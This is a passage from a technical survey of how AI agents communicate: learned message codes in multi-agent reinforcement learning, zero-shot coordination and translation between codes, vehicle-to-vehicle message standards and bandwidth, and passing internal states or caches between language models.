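Unfamiliar behaviour can badly hurt a team even when its agents send no messages. In one game from *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, four agents each chose an action and predicted the others' choices, and all shared a reward for correct predictions. Recurrent agents that had trained together scored 9.97, but replacing two of them with agents that followed fixed rules cut the score to 4.80. Recurrent agents that received no observations still scored 8.94 with their original teammates, so the original teams had mostly been relying on habits. Their score fell to 4.57 after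 the replacement. If the shared reward also counts the replacements' predictions, as its formula suggests, part of the drop comes from their poor guesses.

### Teams mixed from separate runs

*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests how well learned messages work between agents that did not train together. Four predators hunt two prey on an 18×18 grid, and each predator sees only the 5×5 area around it. The researchers trained several teams with each method and then mixed their members. The line-ups were AAAA, AAAB, AABB, AABC and ABCD, where each letter stands for a training run, so no two agents in the last line-up had trained together. Each line-up played 25,000 episodes, with the same starting positions for every method.

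| Agents | Message | Success rate as teams became more mixed |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | None | Nearly unchanged, with a slight decline |
| End-to-end | Two numbers learned from reward | Clear drop |
| Autoencoder | Two numbers trained to describe the observation | Clear drop |
| Language-grounded | Four numbers trained to imitate a language encoder | Drop similar to the end-to-end agents' |
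| Language-trained (LAMARL) | Words from a list of six, such as "Prey North" | Moderate drop, but the highest rate in every line-up |

The silent agents give a rough idea of how much unfamiliar behaviour lowers performance in this game, and the drop is small. Most of the loss among the end-to-end and autoencoder agents therefore probably comes from misread messages. This inference is uncertain, since agents that communicate may also learn to depend on each other more closely, and according to the paper the two causes are hard to separate here. A cleaner test would run a copy of the receiver's message network on the sender's observations, so that every agent receives messages in the code it learned in training. Any remaining loss would then come from behaviour.

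LAMARL's agents learn to produce and interpret descriptions that follow the same rule in every run, so "north" means the same to all of them. An outsider can use the words too. When the researchers typed in the location of an imaginary prey, the agents moved towards it more often than they did without a message. The effect was weaker for "west" because these agents already tended to go west.

*Language Grounded Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-Interpretable Communication* (Li et al., 2024) introduced the language-grounded approach and reported that its messages carried over to unseen teammates, but in the 2025 test they did not. The studies may disagree because they used different implementations and teammates. Imitating a language encoder may also leave too much room for drift. The four-number messages formed much looser clusters by meaning than LAMARL's internal vectors, with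 a silhouette score (a measure of cluster separation, with a maximum of 1) of 0.06 compared with 0.59.

### Why autoencoders disagree

A reconstruction loss requires autoencoded messages to describe what the agent sees but doesn't determine how, which can explain why they failed. Any reversible relabelling of the messages leaves the loss unchanged if the decoder undoes it, as with the coordinates of a hidden state. Agents from one training run may therefore send (0.9, 0.1) for prey to the north, while agents from another send (0.1, 0.9). For the ten-bit messages that Lin and colleagues used, reordering and flipping the bits alone gives 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent codes.

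Lin and colleagues' agents coped with separate autoencoders because each listener had a whole training run to learn each speaker's code. A partner not met in training has had no chance to learn these codes.

### What a fixed format asks of the partner

When agents first meet, a message carrying observations is useful only if its format is fixed in advance. A designer can fix the format by using raw fields, a shared frozen encoder, or words.

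| Format | What the partner needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raw fields | The same field order, units and map coordinates | A robot may lack a sensor that one of the fields requires |
| Shared frozen encoder | The encoder's weights, compatible sensors, and a policy trained on the encoder's output | An update on one side changes the code |
| Words | The same vocabulary, used in the same way | A word may be vague, or depend on an unstated point of view |

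Raw fields are the simplest to support. B can read "door 1, shut, 10:42" with a few lines of code, and published standards already specify such details for road vehicles. A frozen encoder can convey far richer content, but one company has to give its weights to the other, and both companies' robots need sensors that suit the encoder, as with the one used by Jayalath and colleagues. Words need no shared weights, but they can be coarse, as in "Prey North", which gives no distance.

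Intentions are easy to put in a fixed format, such as a bay number, a list of waypoints in map coordinates, or the "stop" and "go" of Fan and colleagues' intersection. The compressed vector in Kim and colleagues' Intention Sharing is not in such a format, although it is derived from a plan. A readable intention also helps with unfamiliar behaviour, because B needs to know less about A's habits if A announces its next move. B still has to know which robot gives way and whether A will do what it announced.

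A hidden state is a much worse fit. Its format would be fixed if every robot ran the same memory network with the same weights, but then no company could retrain that network for its own purposes. A fitted map can translate one agent's vectors into another's, as Ricciardi and colleagues showed with racing cars, and researchers are trying similar alignments between the caches of different language models. But each map works for only one pair of networks, and fitting it usually takes matched data from both. A designer could instead turn the hidden state into probabilities for named facts, such as "door 1 shut, 0.8". Any partner that knows the list of facts could read this message, but it would report a belief rather than a hidden state.

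*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) raises a serious objection to fixed formats in general, arguing that nobody can specify a protocol for every situation in advance or enforce one on agents that different parties control. The history it recounts supports this. Researchers in the 1990s designed agent languages such as KQML to be universal, yet a 1998 review found that agents from different vendors still couldn't communicate. Recent standards for language-model agents, such as MCP and A2A, again rely on everyone conforming.

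That objection is strongest in open settings, where a partner needs some way to handle a code that nobody agreed on beforehand. A warehouse owner, by contrast, can refuse entry to robots that don't use the warehouse's format.

### Learning a community's code from its conversations

If the strangers already understand each other, a newcomer could learn their code by watching them. Cope and McBurney describe how this might work for one-way messages. In their example, one person with a shopping list and a map of the supermarket writes a note, which another person follows. The newcomer has a record of many notes m and the path τ that the shopper took after each.

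The newcomer can learn to write notes from the record alone, by learning which message tends to precede which path. Reading notes is harder because the record shows where the shopper went, not where the writer wanted the shopper to go. The two are the same if writers never make mistakes. Otherwise, a newcomer that copies the shoppers will also copy their confusion.

Cope and McBurney therefore assume that writers usually want paths with a high value V, and usually choose notes that bring the shopper close to the intended path. The best estimate of that path is the τ* that maximizes

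V(τ*) − α d(τ*, τ),

where d is the distance between two paths, and a larger α expresses more trust in the writer's clarity.

Suppose a warehouse robot receives an unknown message and stops one metre short of bay 2 and eight metres from bay 1. Reaching either bay is worth 10, and stopping in the aisle is worth nothing.

| Possible intention | Score with α = 2 | Score with α = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the aisle | 0 | 0 |
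| Go to bay 2 | 8 | −10 |
| Go to bay 1 | −6 | −150 |

With α = 2, the newcomer concludes that the message meant bay 2 and that something went slightly wrong. With α = 20, it concludes that the sender wanted the robot to stop in the aisle.

The paper offers a framework but no experiments, so we can't tell from it how many conversations a newcomer would need. The framework assumes that speakers are sincere and that the newcomer knows what the community values. It also treats every message as an instruction, so a report such as "the door is shut" gets its meaning only from the path the listener takes afterwards, which could differ between listeners.

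### Codes that separate runs can find alone

In zero-shot coordination, the newcomer has no conversations to study. Pairs trained separately can still arrive at the same code if the task makes that code better than every version that reassigns its messages to different meanings. Bullard and colleagues built such a task by making messages differ in the effort they take to send and meanings differ in how often they come up.

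In one game, a robot moves to a spot on a grid to tell a camera which of five goals it has. Longer moves use more energy. The goals follow a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common goal comes up half as often as the first, the third comes up a third as often as the first, and so on. The best code assigns the shortest move to the most common goal.

If the five moves carry penalties of 1 to 5 units, this code has an average penalty of 2.19 units per message, and the reverse assignment has one of 3.81. If all goals were equally common, every assignment would have an average penalty of 3 units, and if moves carried no penalty, every assignment would have an average of zero. In both cases, nothing would lead separate runs to settle on the same code.

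When several moves take equal effort, this solution no longer gives a single code. In the harder version of the game, the robot has 17 moves. One takes the least effort, and the other 16 fall into four groups of four, with equal effort within each group. A pair can pick any one move from each group, which gives 4⁴ = 256 equally good codes for the same ranking of goals.

An existing training method called *other-play* deals with ties by randomly swapping equivalent moves during training, so that the receiver has to give all four moves in a group the same meaning. But other-play needs a list of the equivalences. Bullard and colleagues' algorithm, *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery* (QED), finds them:

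1. Train several pairs separately, and keep the best.
2. For every two pairs, search for a relabelling that turns one pair's policies into the other's.
3. Add the relabellings that fit closely to a list of equivalences.
4. Train new pairs with other-play, using the list.
5. Repeat until agents do as well with strangers as with their training partners.

The figures below are average scores for communicating the right goal, over ten pairs. Always guessing the commonest goal would score 0.44.

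| Training method | No ties, own partner | No ties, new partner | Ties, own partner | Ties, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Self-play, best 10% of runs kept | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Other-play, equivalences supplied | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| QED | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The 0.24 is the most striking result, because a receiver that relied on a new partner's moves did much worse than one that ignored them and guessed. Compared with ordinary self-play, QED scored 0.02 lower with its own training partner and 0.69 higher with a new one.

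Removing either ingredient made QED fail in the version with ties. The cross-play score was 0.27 with free moves and, with equally common goals, 0.20, which is no better than chance.

The game is tiny, and its policies are networks without a hidden layer. The method also requires both sides to run the same algorithm, with the same effort needed for each signal and the same frequency for each meaning. If most deliveries go to bay 1 in one company's warehouse and to bay 2 in the other's, each company's robots will use the easiest signal for a different bay. Radio messages of equal length would all take the same effort, so the agents would have no difference to exploit unless a designer allowed messages of different lengths. Bullard and colleagues also warn that a run which ends slightly short of the best code can lead to total failure with a stranger, or cause QED to infer a false equivalence.

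### Translating messages by the beliefs they produce

A translator would let each partner keep its own code, but nobody has a text in both languages to build one from. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) avoids the need for such a text by comparing what a listener would believe after each message. "Neuralese" is the paper's name for the vectors that trained agents exchange.

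Let x_a be the speaker's situation, x_b the listener's, and z the message. By Bayes' rule, a listener who knows how speakers use z should believe

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) ∝ p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b).

The translation of z is the message z′ in the other language that gives the smallest average difference (KL divergence) between β(z, x_b) and β(z′, x_b) across the situations in which speakers would use both messages.

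Suppose a door is shut half the time, and a robot sends a certain vector only when it is shut. Human workers say "OK" 70% of the time, whether or not the door is shut. Otherwise they correctly say "it's shut" or "it's open". A translator that picks the phrase humans are most likely to use in the same situation would choose "OK", which leaves the listener thinking there is a 50% chance that the door is shut. A translator that picks the phrase that gives the listener the same belief as the vector would choose "it's shut", because both make the listener certain that the door is shut.

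A translation that preserves belief doesn't always produce the best action. In Andreas and colleagues' example, one language has a word for every shape, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of the target. The closest translation of "hexagon" is "many", but if the hexagon is large and the other many-sided shape is small, a listener who hears "many" can't tell which lever to pull. The false translation "few" would lead the listener to pull the right one. Andreas and colleagues chose to preserve belief anyway, because they also wanted people to understand what the agents were communicating.

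They proved a bound on the expected reward lost through this choice. In a game with one message, one action and rewards between 0 and 1, a listener who acts rationally loses at most √(2D) if the average difference in belief is at most D. The loss is therefore at most 0.2 when D is 0.02. When D reaches 0.5, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1.

The hardest test was a driving game in which two cars that can't see each other have to cross a junction. Andreas and colleagues collected nearly 400 games between people, with over 2,000 messages. A listener had to decide from one message which of two situations the speaker had been in, so random guessing would score 0.50.

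| Speaker and listener | Random translation | Likeliest phrase | Matched beliefs | Same language, no translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent to model of a human | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 (human speaker) |
| Human to trained agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 (agent speaker) |

Matching beliefs was the only method that beat guessing, but it recovered less than a third of what a shared language provided. The effect on driving was smaller. Trained agents paired with recorded human drivers completed 67% of games with matched beliefs and 64% with random translations. Two agents using their own code completed 71%. The recorded drivers couldn't react to anything the agent did, so this tested only listening. Results were better in two simpler games, one about colours and one about pictures of birds. In the colour game, a model of a human listener did slightly better with translated neuralese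 than with human descriptions.

The method works on vectors computed from an agent's memory, so it can convey hidden states to an outsider. However, the outsider receives only a short phrase from a fixed list, and the rest of the vector is lost. The translator also needs a model of when each side sends each message. Building that model requires recordings or a copy of the partner's policy, and robots that meet for the first time at a loading bay have neither.

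### Ordinary language between different models

Agents built on language models start with a common code, because most words had settled meanings before anyone trained the models. Davidson and colleagues tested how well this code lets two agents work together. The agents receive copies of the same 6×6 maze, each with about half of the squares hidden, and must agree on every move. They can write whatever they like for up to 50 turns. The score is the fraction of the shortest route they complete, so 1 means they reached the goal, and moving away from the goal can make the score negative.

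Of the 32 models, half came close to a perfect score when they worked alone with the full map. About a third did significantly worse when they worked alone but had to combine the two half-maps. Nearly all did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. Small models distilled from larger ones had some of the biggest drops.

These partners had identical weights, so different training can't explain the failures. In one dialogue, two copies of Grok 3 used coordinates such as (1, 2) without specifying whether the row or the column came first, and each assumed a different order. The mismatch went unnoticed at first because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in either order. The two copies had settled most of the format in words but left out the coordinate order, which a raw-field standard would have specified.

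Better models tended to settle such details themselves. OpenAI's o3 began by proposing a full coordinate scheme, stating the starting position and asking for the missing squares. GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the map symbols meant. Across a large sample of dialogues, Davidson and colleagues found that agents that did more to establish common ground scored higher, controlling for model family and route length.

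Pairs of different models did best when the stronger one spoke first. When o3 spoke second, it partly copied the weaker model's style and stopped trying to establish the whole map. Pairing models from different companies sometimes lowered performance further. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other.

The models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may have closed part of the gap, but it hasn't gone away. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested 13 models in a long survival-style task with crafting and exploration, and found that they performed worse when they had to coordinate than in a single-agent version. Each team consisted of copies of one model, so the paper doesn't measure the added effect of pairing models from different companies.

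Davidson and colleagues also tried letting o3 write only the opening message before a weaker model took over its side of the conversation. Scores rose sharply for both weaker models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, even though o3 had seen only its own half of the maze and could not have given away the solution. o3 helped much less when it joined after two weak models had exchanged four messages.

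## Message size and delay, with road vehicles as the case

Even when both agents can interpret a message, it has to fit within the channel's capacity and arrive in time to be useful. Warehouse robots may have a fast private network, but road vehicles share a crowded radio band and mostly meet vehicles they have not encountered before.

### What one message costs

Sixteen bits can encode a coordinate to the nearest centimetre over a range of 655 metres. The following comparison of typical messages uses coordinates of that size.

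| Message | Contents | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 128 numbers of 32 bits | 4,096 |
| Object list | 10 objects, each with two coordinates and an 8-bit type | 400 |
| Planned path | 5 points, each with two coordinates and a 16-bit time | 240 |

If 50 vehicles each send ten messages a second, the hidden states take about 2 million bits per second in total, the object lists 200,000 and the paths 120,000. Rounding the hidden state to 8 bits per number cuts each hidden-state message to 1,024 bits, which is still larger than the object list or the path. But the object list grows with the number of objects in the scene, and at 103 objects it is larger than the unrounded hidden state.

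Every message also needs a header and, on the road, usually a digital signature. If these add 1,000 bits, a message carrying the hidden state is about 4 times as long as one carrying the path, instead of 17 times. Once the content is much shorter than the header and signature, shortening it further saves very little.

### How messages age

Suppose car A reports a van moving at 15 metres per second, and the report reaches car B after 0.2 seconds. By then the van has moved 3 metres. If the report includes the van's speed and the time of the sighting, B can correct for this. If the van started braking at 6 m/s² just after the sighting, the corrected position is off by ½ × 6 × 0.2² = 0.12 metres. With a delay of one second, it is off by 3 metres.

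A plan sent by A already covers the moment when it arrives. A path with five points half a second apart describes the next 2.5 seconds, so 2.3 seconds of it remain after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The path stays accurate until A replans, after which it may be completely wrong. If A replans at random, once every five seconds on average, the chance that the plan still holds is 96% after 0.2 seconds and 82% after one second.

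A hidden state can contain both kinds of content without labelling either. Its time stamp shows when A sent it, but the vector may mix a van seen just now, a closed lane seen a minute ago and A's inclination to turn. With separate fields, B could update the van's estimated position and leave the lane's unchanged, but it can't do that with a single mixed vector. A receiver trained with a constant delay can learn to correct for it, but radio delays vary, so the receiver would need to be trained on many delays and given the age of each message as an input.

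In *Embodied Semantic Communication for Collective Autonomous Agents*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that raw video and point clouds overload wireless links, and that learned vectors are fragile when the link is imperfect. They propose sending short statements of meaning instead. In their example, a warehouse robot in a blocked corridor broadcasts "left corridor: temporarily occluded by a moving asset". The receiver can tell from "temporarily" that the report will soon be out of date.

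### One byte per defender

In *Decentralization of Multiagent Policies by Learning What to Communicate*, Paulos, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested how short a learned message can be. They used a game where defenders move around a circle and try to catch intruders before they get inside. Each defender knows its own position and those of the intruders it can see. The defenders learned to copy an expert program that sees the whole game and assigns defenders to intruders, rather than learning from reward. Messages contained zero to seven 8-bit values.

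The defenders did poorly without messages. When every defender could see all the intruders, messages containing a single value brought the team's performance close to the expert's, and adding more values hardly helped. When defenders could see only the 180 degrees facing outwards, they needed two values.

To find out what the single value meant, Paulos and colleagues moved one intruder around the field and recorded a defender's message. With the full view, the message changed only when the defender moved. The agents had converted their two coordinates into one angle and left out the intruders, which everyone could already see. With the half view, the message depended on both the defender's position and the intruders it saw.

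One byte is enough here because 256 values evenly spaced around a circle of circumference 6.28 would be about 0.025 apart, a quarter of the distance at which a defender catches an intruder. Intentions would have added little under the full view, because all the defenders copy the same expert.

The half view is a harder test. Two bytes can't list the coordinates of several intruders, so the agents must have selected or combined what they saw. Paulos and colleagues take this as a sign that the messages contained the information needed for the decision rather than a summary of the view. But the agents shared one set of weights, and the messages arrived without delay.

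### Squeezing a learned message

*Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, from September 2026, uses a method called MARC to compress messages of ten numbers. MARC applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the ten numbers as the strengths of ten cosine waves. The sender transmits only some of the strengths, and the receiver rebuilds ten approximate numbers from them. Agents trained with messages cut to eight, six, four or two numbers still learned, but their performance fell as the messages shrank. In one of two tasks, agents using the simpler of two learning methods did much better with compressed messages than with none.

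The paper tested only compression, though it calls this a lossy channel. Every message arrived, and the same fixed calculation distorted each one, so the agents could adapt to it. By contrast, a radio link drops whole messages unpredictably. The cosine step may add nothing, so it would help to know how agents do when they learn a six-number message directly.

MARC also trains messages to help predict the sender's next observation. In one StarCraft battle, this narrowed the range of message values from roughly ±10 to ±4. At a fixed rounding step, this saves about 1.3 bits per number. But if training merely scaled the values down, the receiver would need a finer step to tell them apart, and the saving would disappear.

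### The messages that vehicles exchange

Cars from different makers can't train together, so they need a fixed message format. The American engineering society SAE and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) define most of the messages.

| Message | Region | Contents | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Safety Message (BSM) | US | The sender's position, speed and heading | Observation |
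| Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM) | Europe | The sender's current state | Observation |
| Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM) | Europe | A sudden event, such as an accident that closes a lane | Observation |
| Collective Perception Message (CPM) | Europe | Other objects that the sender's sensors detect | Observation |
| Manoeuvre Coordination Message (MCM) | Europe, with a US counterpart | Planned trajectories, requests and offers | Intention |

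The formats for observations are further along than those for intentions. ETSI's *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024) describes status-sharing, the class that includes CAMs, DENMs and CPMs, as "day 1 functionality" on which manoeuvre coordination will build. The CPM has had a full specification since June 2023. For the MCM, the 2024 document is only a study in preparation for a standard, and it collects competing proposals from French, German and European projects. SAE published the first edition of the American counterpart, *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service*, in March 2023. A published standard doesn't mean that cars on the road send the message.

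Even a fixed message format needs maintenance. The September 2024 revision of SAE's *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary*, the American list of message definitions, restores compatibility with the 2020 version, presumably because a revision in between had broken it.

### What a car reports about others

ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023) shows how engineers handle message size and the age of data in a hand-designed format. A Collective Perception Message (CPM) gives each object's position and the time of detection, so a receiver can correct for delay. It can also describe the areas that the sender's sensors cover, so a receiver can tell an empty lane from one outside their coverage.

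A car considers sending a CPM every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. By default, it includes another vehicle if at least one of these is true:

- it has only just detected the vehicle;
- the vehicle has moved more than 4 metres since it last appeared in a message;
- its speed has changed by more than 0.5 metres per second;
- its direction has changed by at least 4 degrees;
- a full second has passed since it last appeared.

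At the shortest interval, a van moving steadily at 15 metres per second appears in every third message and a parked car in every tenth. A van braking at 6 m/s² appears in every message, because its speed changes by 0.6 metres per second between messages. These messages resemble learned messages that contain only prediction errors, but they carry the object's actual state, so the receiver doesn't need to know what the sender expected. A stricter rule applies to reports of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. If any one of them has gone unreported for half a second, the next message should include them all.

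When the channel is too busy, a car can send messages less often or send less data each time. For cars that can use several channels, ETSI bases the choice on how useful the data about each object is to others. If all the objects are about equally useful to report, the car first sends less often, which makes every report a little older. If a few are much more useful than the others, it leaves out the rest and keeps those few up to date.

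One suggested measure lowers an object's value each time another station reports it, and a second lowers it when the object transmits its own presence. Paulos and colleagues' defenders similarly learned to leave out what others already knew. But ETSI notes that several independent reports can expose a faulty or manipulated one, and suppressing duplicates leaves fewer reports to compare. As a safeguard, it suggests limiting how many times in a row a car may leave an object out, with a default of ten.

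### From intention to agreement

ETSI points out that other cars can't observe a driver's chosen route or comfort limits, so they slow down and wait for larger gaps. An MCM can supply the missing information by giving the planned trajectory. This plan is more reliable when it comes from an automated car, which normally keeps to it, than from a human driver, who may ignore the navigation system or make a mistake.

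Cars that have shared their intentions still need to agree on who gives way. ETSI treats this *agreement-seeking* as a separate step after intent-sharing. A car requests a manoeuvre or offers to help with one, and the others accept, refuse or propose an alternative. With several cars, this can take several rounds, each of which adds delay. A further class, *prescriptive* messages, lets an authorised sender such as an ambulance ask others to clear a path.

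Once the cars have agreed on a manoeuvre, the observations in their ordinary CAMs show whether they are carrying it out. ETSI treats these CAMs as implicit acknowledgements.

### Raw data, features or objects

Cars can also share what they see at an earlier stage of processing, which researchers call *cooperative perception*. They can send raw sensor data, a list of detected objects, or the intermediate features that a neural network computes while turning the data into the list. The features usually form a bird's-eye-view map, a grid seen from above with a vector of numbers in each cell.

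The sizes below are illustrative calculations rather than measurements. They assume that one car has a link of 6 million bits per second to itself.

| What the car sends | Assumed contents | Bits | Sending time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar sweep | 100,000 points, 4 numbers of 32 bits each | 12,800,000 | 2.1 s |
| Full feature map | 10,000 cells, 64 numbers of 32 bits each | 20,480,000 | 3.4 s |
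| Compressed feature map | 10,000 cells, 8 numbers of 8 bits each | 640,000 | 0.11 s |
| Selected cells | 500 compressed cells, each with a 14-bit address | 39,000 | 0.007 s |
| Object list | 20 boxes, 8 numbers of 16 bits each | 2,560 | 0.0004 s |

A van moving at 15 metres per second travels 32 metres in the time it takes to send the raw sweep. Sending the feature map instead saves no time unless the sender compresses it or sends only the cells that matter.

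*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 400 publications on connected vehicles. It places raw data near the upper limit for accuracy, provided that clocks and positions are nearly perfect and bandwidth is ample. Features often score higher than object lists on the same benchmarks. Object lists are the shortest messages, are least affected by lost messages and are the easiest to use between different makes of car. The review is narrative and doesn't pool results, and most of the evidence comes from simulation, curated datasets and offline tests.

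Object lists lose accuracy because each car decides alone what counts as an object. Suppose the odds that a cyclist is behind a parked lorry are 1 to 20, and two cars each catch a glimpse that multiplies the odds by 10. Each car then estimates the odds at 1 to 2. If cars report only objects they estimate are more likely than not to be there, neither reports a cyclist. If the glimpses are independent, the combined odds are 5 to 1, and a car that received the other's raw data or features could calculate this. A CPM can reduce the loss by including doubtful objects with a quality score, but not if the detector has already discarded the cyclist.

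Raw data and features need accurate alignment. If a car misjudges its heading by one degree, everything it reports at 50 metres shifts sideways by almost 0.9 metres. Delay causes similar errors. Some systems predict where the delayed features would be by now, but they still make mistakes when the scene changes quickly. Hu and colleagues report that lost messages and unsynchronised clocks can change which method performs best. A ranking from tests with a perfect channel may therefore not hold on the road.

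Another way to save bandwidth is to send data only on request. A car with an uncertain estimate of one part of the scene requests data on that part from a neighbour with a better view. This avoids sending unneeded cells, but the request adds delay.

### When two cars use different feature networks

Features have the same weakness as hidden states, because each network arranges its numbers in its own way. Suppose two cars see the same van, and each cell has two numbers. Car A's network puts the evidence for a vehicle first and the evidence for free road second, while car B's does the reverse.

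| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A's own features | 1 | 0 |
| B's features, as sent | 0 | 1 |
| Average that A computes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A was certain about the van, but B's message left it undecided even though the two agreed. Real networks may also differ in the size of their cells and the number of values in each, or one may use cameras while the other uses lidar. A may then be unable to combine the two maps at all.

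An *adapter* repairs this by translating features. In the example, it only has to swap B's two numbers, after which the average is (1, 0). With real networks, the adapter is a small network that needs training. Hu and colleagues list two recent methods of this kind, HEAL (2024) and STAMP (2025). HEAL aligns the features of different kinds of agent. STAMP uses adapters and *reverters*, where the sender's adapter converts the sender's features into a common format and the receiver's reverter converts them into the receiver's own format.

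The common format reduces the number of translators needed. Ten makers would need 90 to translate directly from each maker's network to every other. With the common format, each maker needs one adapter and one reverter, 20 in all, and an eleventh maker can join without the others changing anything.

An adapter can't restore what the sender's network has discarded. The makers also have to agree on the common format and keep it stable, much as they do for object lists. The CPM has no field for neural features, so cars would need a new standard before they could send these features to other makers' cars. A maker that retrains its perception network may also have to refit its adapter and reverter, whereas its object lists can keep the same format.

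## Internal states passed between language models

Agents built on language models normally exchange text, which any other model can read. In many papers since 2025, they send internal states instead, so designers again have to choose what a message should carry, as the designers of CommNet and its successors did. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen such methods and gives three reasons why they became practical: companies released large models with open weights, engineers built tools for storing and moving attention caches, and software frameworks made it cheap to run several agents together.

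One argument for passing internal states is speed. A model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the receiver then has to process it. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) timed two small models working on the same question. An exchange in text took 1,596 milliseconds, including 1,312 for the sender's writing, while an exchange of internal states took 445.

The other argument for passing internal states is that they have more capacity than text. A token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, whereas a vector of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 131,072. This comparison overstates the vector's advantage, because a vector need not hold as much information as its size allows, and a message of a thousand tokens can carry up to about 17,000 bits. If the sender only has to pass on a document, forwarding the document itself loses nothing.

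### Embeddings, hidden states and caches

A transformer, the network behind most language models, processes tokens through a stack of layers. Liu distinguishes three things that a sender can take from it:

- An *embedding* is the vector that represents a token at the input of the first layer.
- A *hidden state* is the output of one complete layer for one token.
- The *KV cache* is the collection of keys and values that every attention layer has computed for every token so far.

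A recurrent agent's hidden state is its whole memory, but in a transformer a hidden state belongs to a single token at a single layer. The cache is closer to a memory, because the model accesses earlier text only through the keys and values stored there. It uses the same attention formula as TarMAC, matching the new token's query against the stored keys.

### Placing one model's cache before another's prompt

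LatentMAS, from Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, passes a cache between copies of one model, A and B:

1. A reads its instructions and the question, and stores a key and a value for each token at every layer.
2. A then "thinks" for up to 80 steps without writing. At each step, it feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, after a fixed matrix has converted the state into the form of an embedding. Each step adds an entry to the cache.
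3. The system copies A's keys and values to B.
4. At each layer, it places them in front of B's own: K = [K_A; K_B] and V = [V_A; V_B].
5. B generates its answer, attending to A's entries as though it had processed them itself.

B can use the entries because it has the same weights as A. Training fits a model's queries to its own keys, so a model with different weights would search for facts in the wrong places, like the receiver in the swapped-coordinates example.

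Positions have to match too. Many models mark a token's position by rotating its key through an angle that grows with the position, so that attention depends on the distance between tokens. *Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) puts B's instructions before A's cache. If the instructions take up 50 positions, A's entries move from positions 1–200 to 51–250, and the system rotates each key to match. Jin and colleagues expect the cache to have about the same effect as the text it was computed from only if both agents share weights and position encoding, so they use one model throughout.

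Even then the match is approximate in their arrangement, because A computed its entries without seeing B's instructions. When A's cache comes first and B reads its own prompt afterwards, the entries are exactly what B would have computed from the same input. Zou and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect and call the transfer "lossless". The theorem shows that B loses nothing compared with receiving A's input and latent steps directly, but not that B learns more than it could from reading the same documents.

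Zou and colleagues report accuracy up to 14.6% higher than their baselines, with 71–84% fewer output tokens and answers about four times as fast. The gains vary. On one set of easy science questions, LatentMAS was 2.2 points more accurate than text with a 4-billion-parameter model but 0.3 points less accurate with an 8-billion-parameter one.

### Interlat: sending the last layer

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Interlat, a system that sends hidden states instead of a cache. The sender writes a plan, and the system collects the last-layer state for each token. A trained adapter rescales these vectors, and the receiver gets them as input in place of the plan's words.

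The receiver has to learn to use them. Its training loss has three parts:

L = L_task + λ_S L_sep + λ_A L_align.

L_task rewards the correct response. L_sep pushes the receiver's predictions given the right message away from those given a message from another task, so that the receiver can't ignore the content. L_align keeps its predictions close to those it would make from the written plan. In training, Du and colleagues also replace a random share of the states, starting with the first, with embeddings of the plan's words. For roughly the first 2,000 steps, the receiver treated right and wrong messages alike, then quickly learned to tell them apart. Without the adapter, success on familiar tasks fell from 70% to 4%.

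The main test was ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. The figures are success rates in per cent on familiar and new tasks.

| Receiver | Interlat | Written plan in place of the states | States from another task | Agent trained on written plans | Agent trained without plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 70.5 / 65.4 | 64.3 / 62.4 | 61.4 / 61.9 | 67.1 / 64.9 | 65.7 / 62.7 |
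| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 61.2 / 57.5 | 54.5 / 47.3 | 53.6 / 47.0 | 57.9 / 50.8 | 57.1 / 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70.7 / 70.9 | 62.9 / 60.8 | 65.0 / 63.4 | 69.4 / 70.8 | 67.2 / 70.3 |

The fourth column is a fairer comparison than the second, where Interlat looks far better than text, because the agent in the fourth column learned to use written plans. Interlat's lead over that agent on new tasks is 6.7 points for the smallest model and half a point or less for the other two. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the agent trained on written plans scored 38.4% and Interlat 36.9%, although Interlat was slightly ahead on the hardest problems.

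Du and colleagues also trained a sender to compress its message to eight vectors, which cut the time needed to produce it from 9.2 seconds to 0.2. With the compressed message, the 7-billion-parameter receiver succeeded on 66.4% of familiar tasks and 60.5% of new ones, compared with 62.1% and 62.2% with no message. So the short message still helped on familiar tasks, but there is no sign that it helped on new ones.

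### Translating a cache between different models

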